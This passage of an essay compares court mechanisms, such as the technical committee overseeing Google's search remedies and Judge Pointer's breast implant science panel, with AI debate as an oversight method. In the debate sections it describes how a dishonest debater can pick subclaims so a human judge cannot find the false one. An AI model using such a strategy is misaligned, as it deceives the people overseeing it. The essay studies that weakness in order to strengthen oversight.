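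### A technical committee for Google

Courts can also appoint specialists after a ruling to check that the losing party complies. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. According to Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, he issued a final judgment in December 2025. The judgment requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Checking whether Google has done so requires knowledge of a complicated system that Google built and runs.

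Mehta therefore ordered a technical committee with expertise in fields such as software engineering, information retrieval and AI. According to PYMNTS, its members can't have worked for Google or its rivals within a set period, and they can see Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules. This access guards against concealment. McLachlan, by contrast, had to ask the Post Office and Fujitsu for information without knowing what they had.

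The committee is independent of Google, but it is less neutral than Pointer's panel. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) calls it an independent body of experts, but according to the court's opinion, published by the Department of Justice, it will help the plaintiffs enforce the judgment. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reports that Mehta approved the first three members at the plaintiffs' request in January 2026 and that Google did not oppose them. Those three then chose two more, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. Both Google and the plaintiffs have appealed Mehta's rulings.

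### Who divides the question

Pointer's panel and recursive debate both split a large question into smaller ones, but they differ in who chooses the smaller questions. In the strategy Barnes and Christiano describe, the dishonest debater chooses subclaims so that nobody can tell which one is false. In prover-estimator debate, the prover still chooses the subclaims. In court, a neutral person usually divides the question, although concurrent expert evidence ("hot-tubbing") lets the parties' experts divide it together.

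Suppose a factory owner claims that a chemical did not cause a worker's illness. If the owner's lawyers can divide the question, they may make two claims:

1. The worker's exposure never went above level X.
2. Exposure up to level X is harmless.

If the chemical did cause the illness, one of these claims is false. But the lawyers can choose an X at which the factory's records are incomplete and the medical research is limited, so that nobody can tell which one is false. This works much like the choice made in the RSA-2048 argument.

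A neutral judge has no reason to choose that X, and could instead ask whether people who worked with the chemical fell ill more often than similar people who did not. That question avoids X, and somebody might be able to answer it. Letting a neutral person choose the split therefore removes an important way to hide an error, as long as that person knows enough to ask a better question.

The breast implant panel shows how much depends on that knowledge. Its members asked several times for a polymer chemist, but the chemist reported only after they had finished their work. One expert thought the chemistry no longer mattered, because the panel had found no immune disturbance that needed a chemical explanation. Another regretted having nobody to assess the neurological and psychiatric tests used in some of the studies, and some plaintiffs' lawyers thought the lack of a pathologist or a polymer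 chemist was fatal to the report. Pointer also told the panel to leave out local injuries, such as pain or disfigurement around the implant. Women could still sue over those injuries, but someone who read only the panel's conclusions might have thought it had cleared implants of every kind of harm.

Self-interested opponents can help a neutral person frame the questions. Lawyers on both sides reviewed Pointer's draft questions, and he accepted many of their suggestions. In the Hayes trial, Cooke rejected the defence's correction to his directions, and the mistake stood until the Supreme Court corrected it. When a neutral person splits a dispute into questions, the split is therefore safer if the parties can challenge it before anyone answers them, and if someone other than its author can review the challenge.

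Dividing a question neutrally would be harder in an AI debate than in court, because the human judge knows less than the debaters and may not see which questions would expose the error. A third AI system could divide the question for the judge, but the developers would need a way to tell whether that system was competent and neutral.
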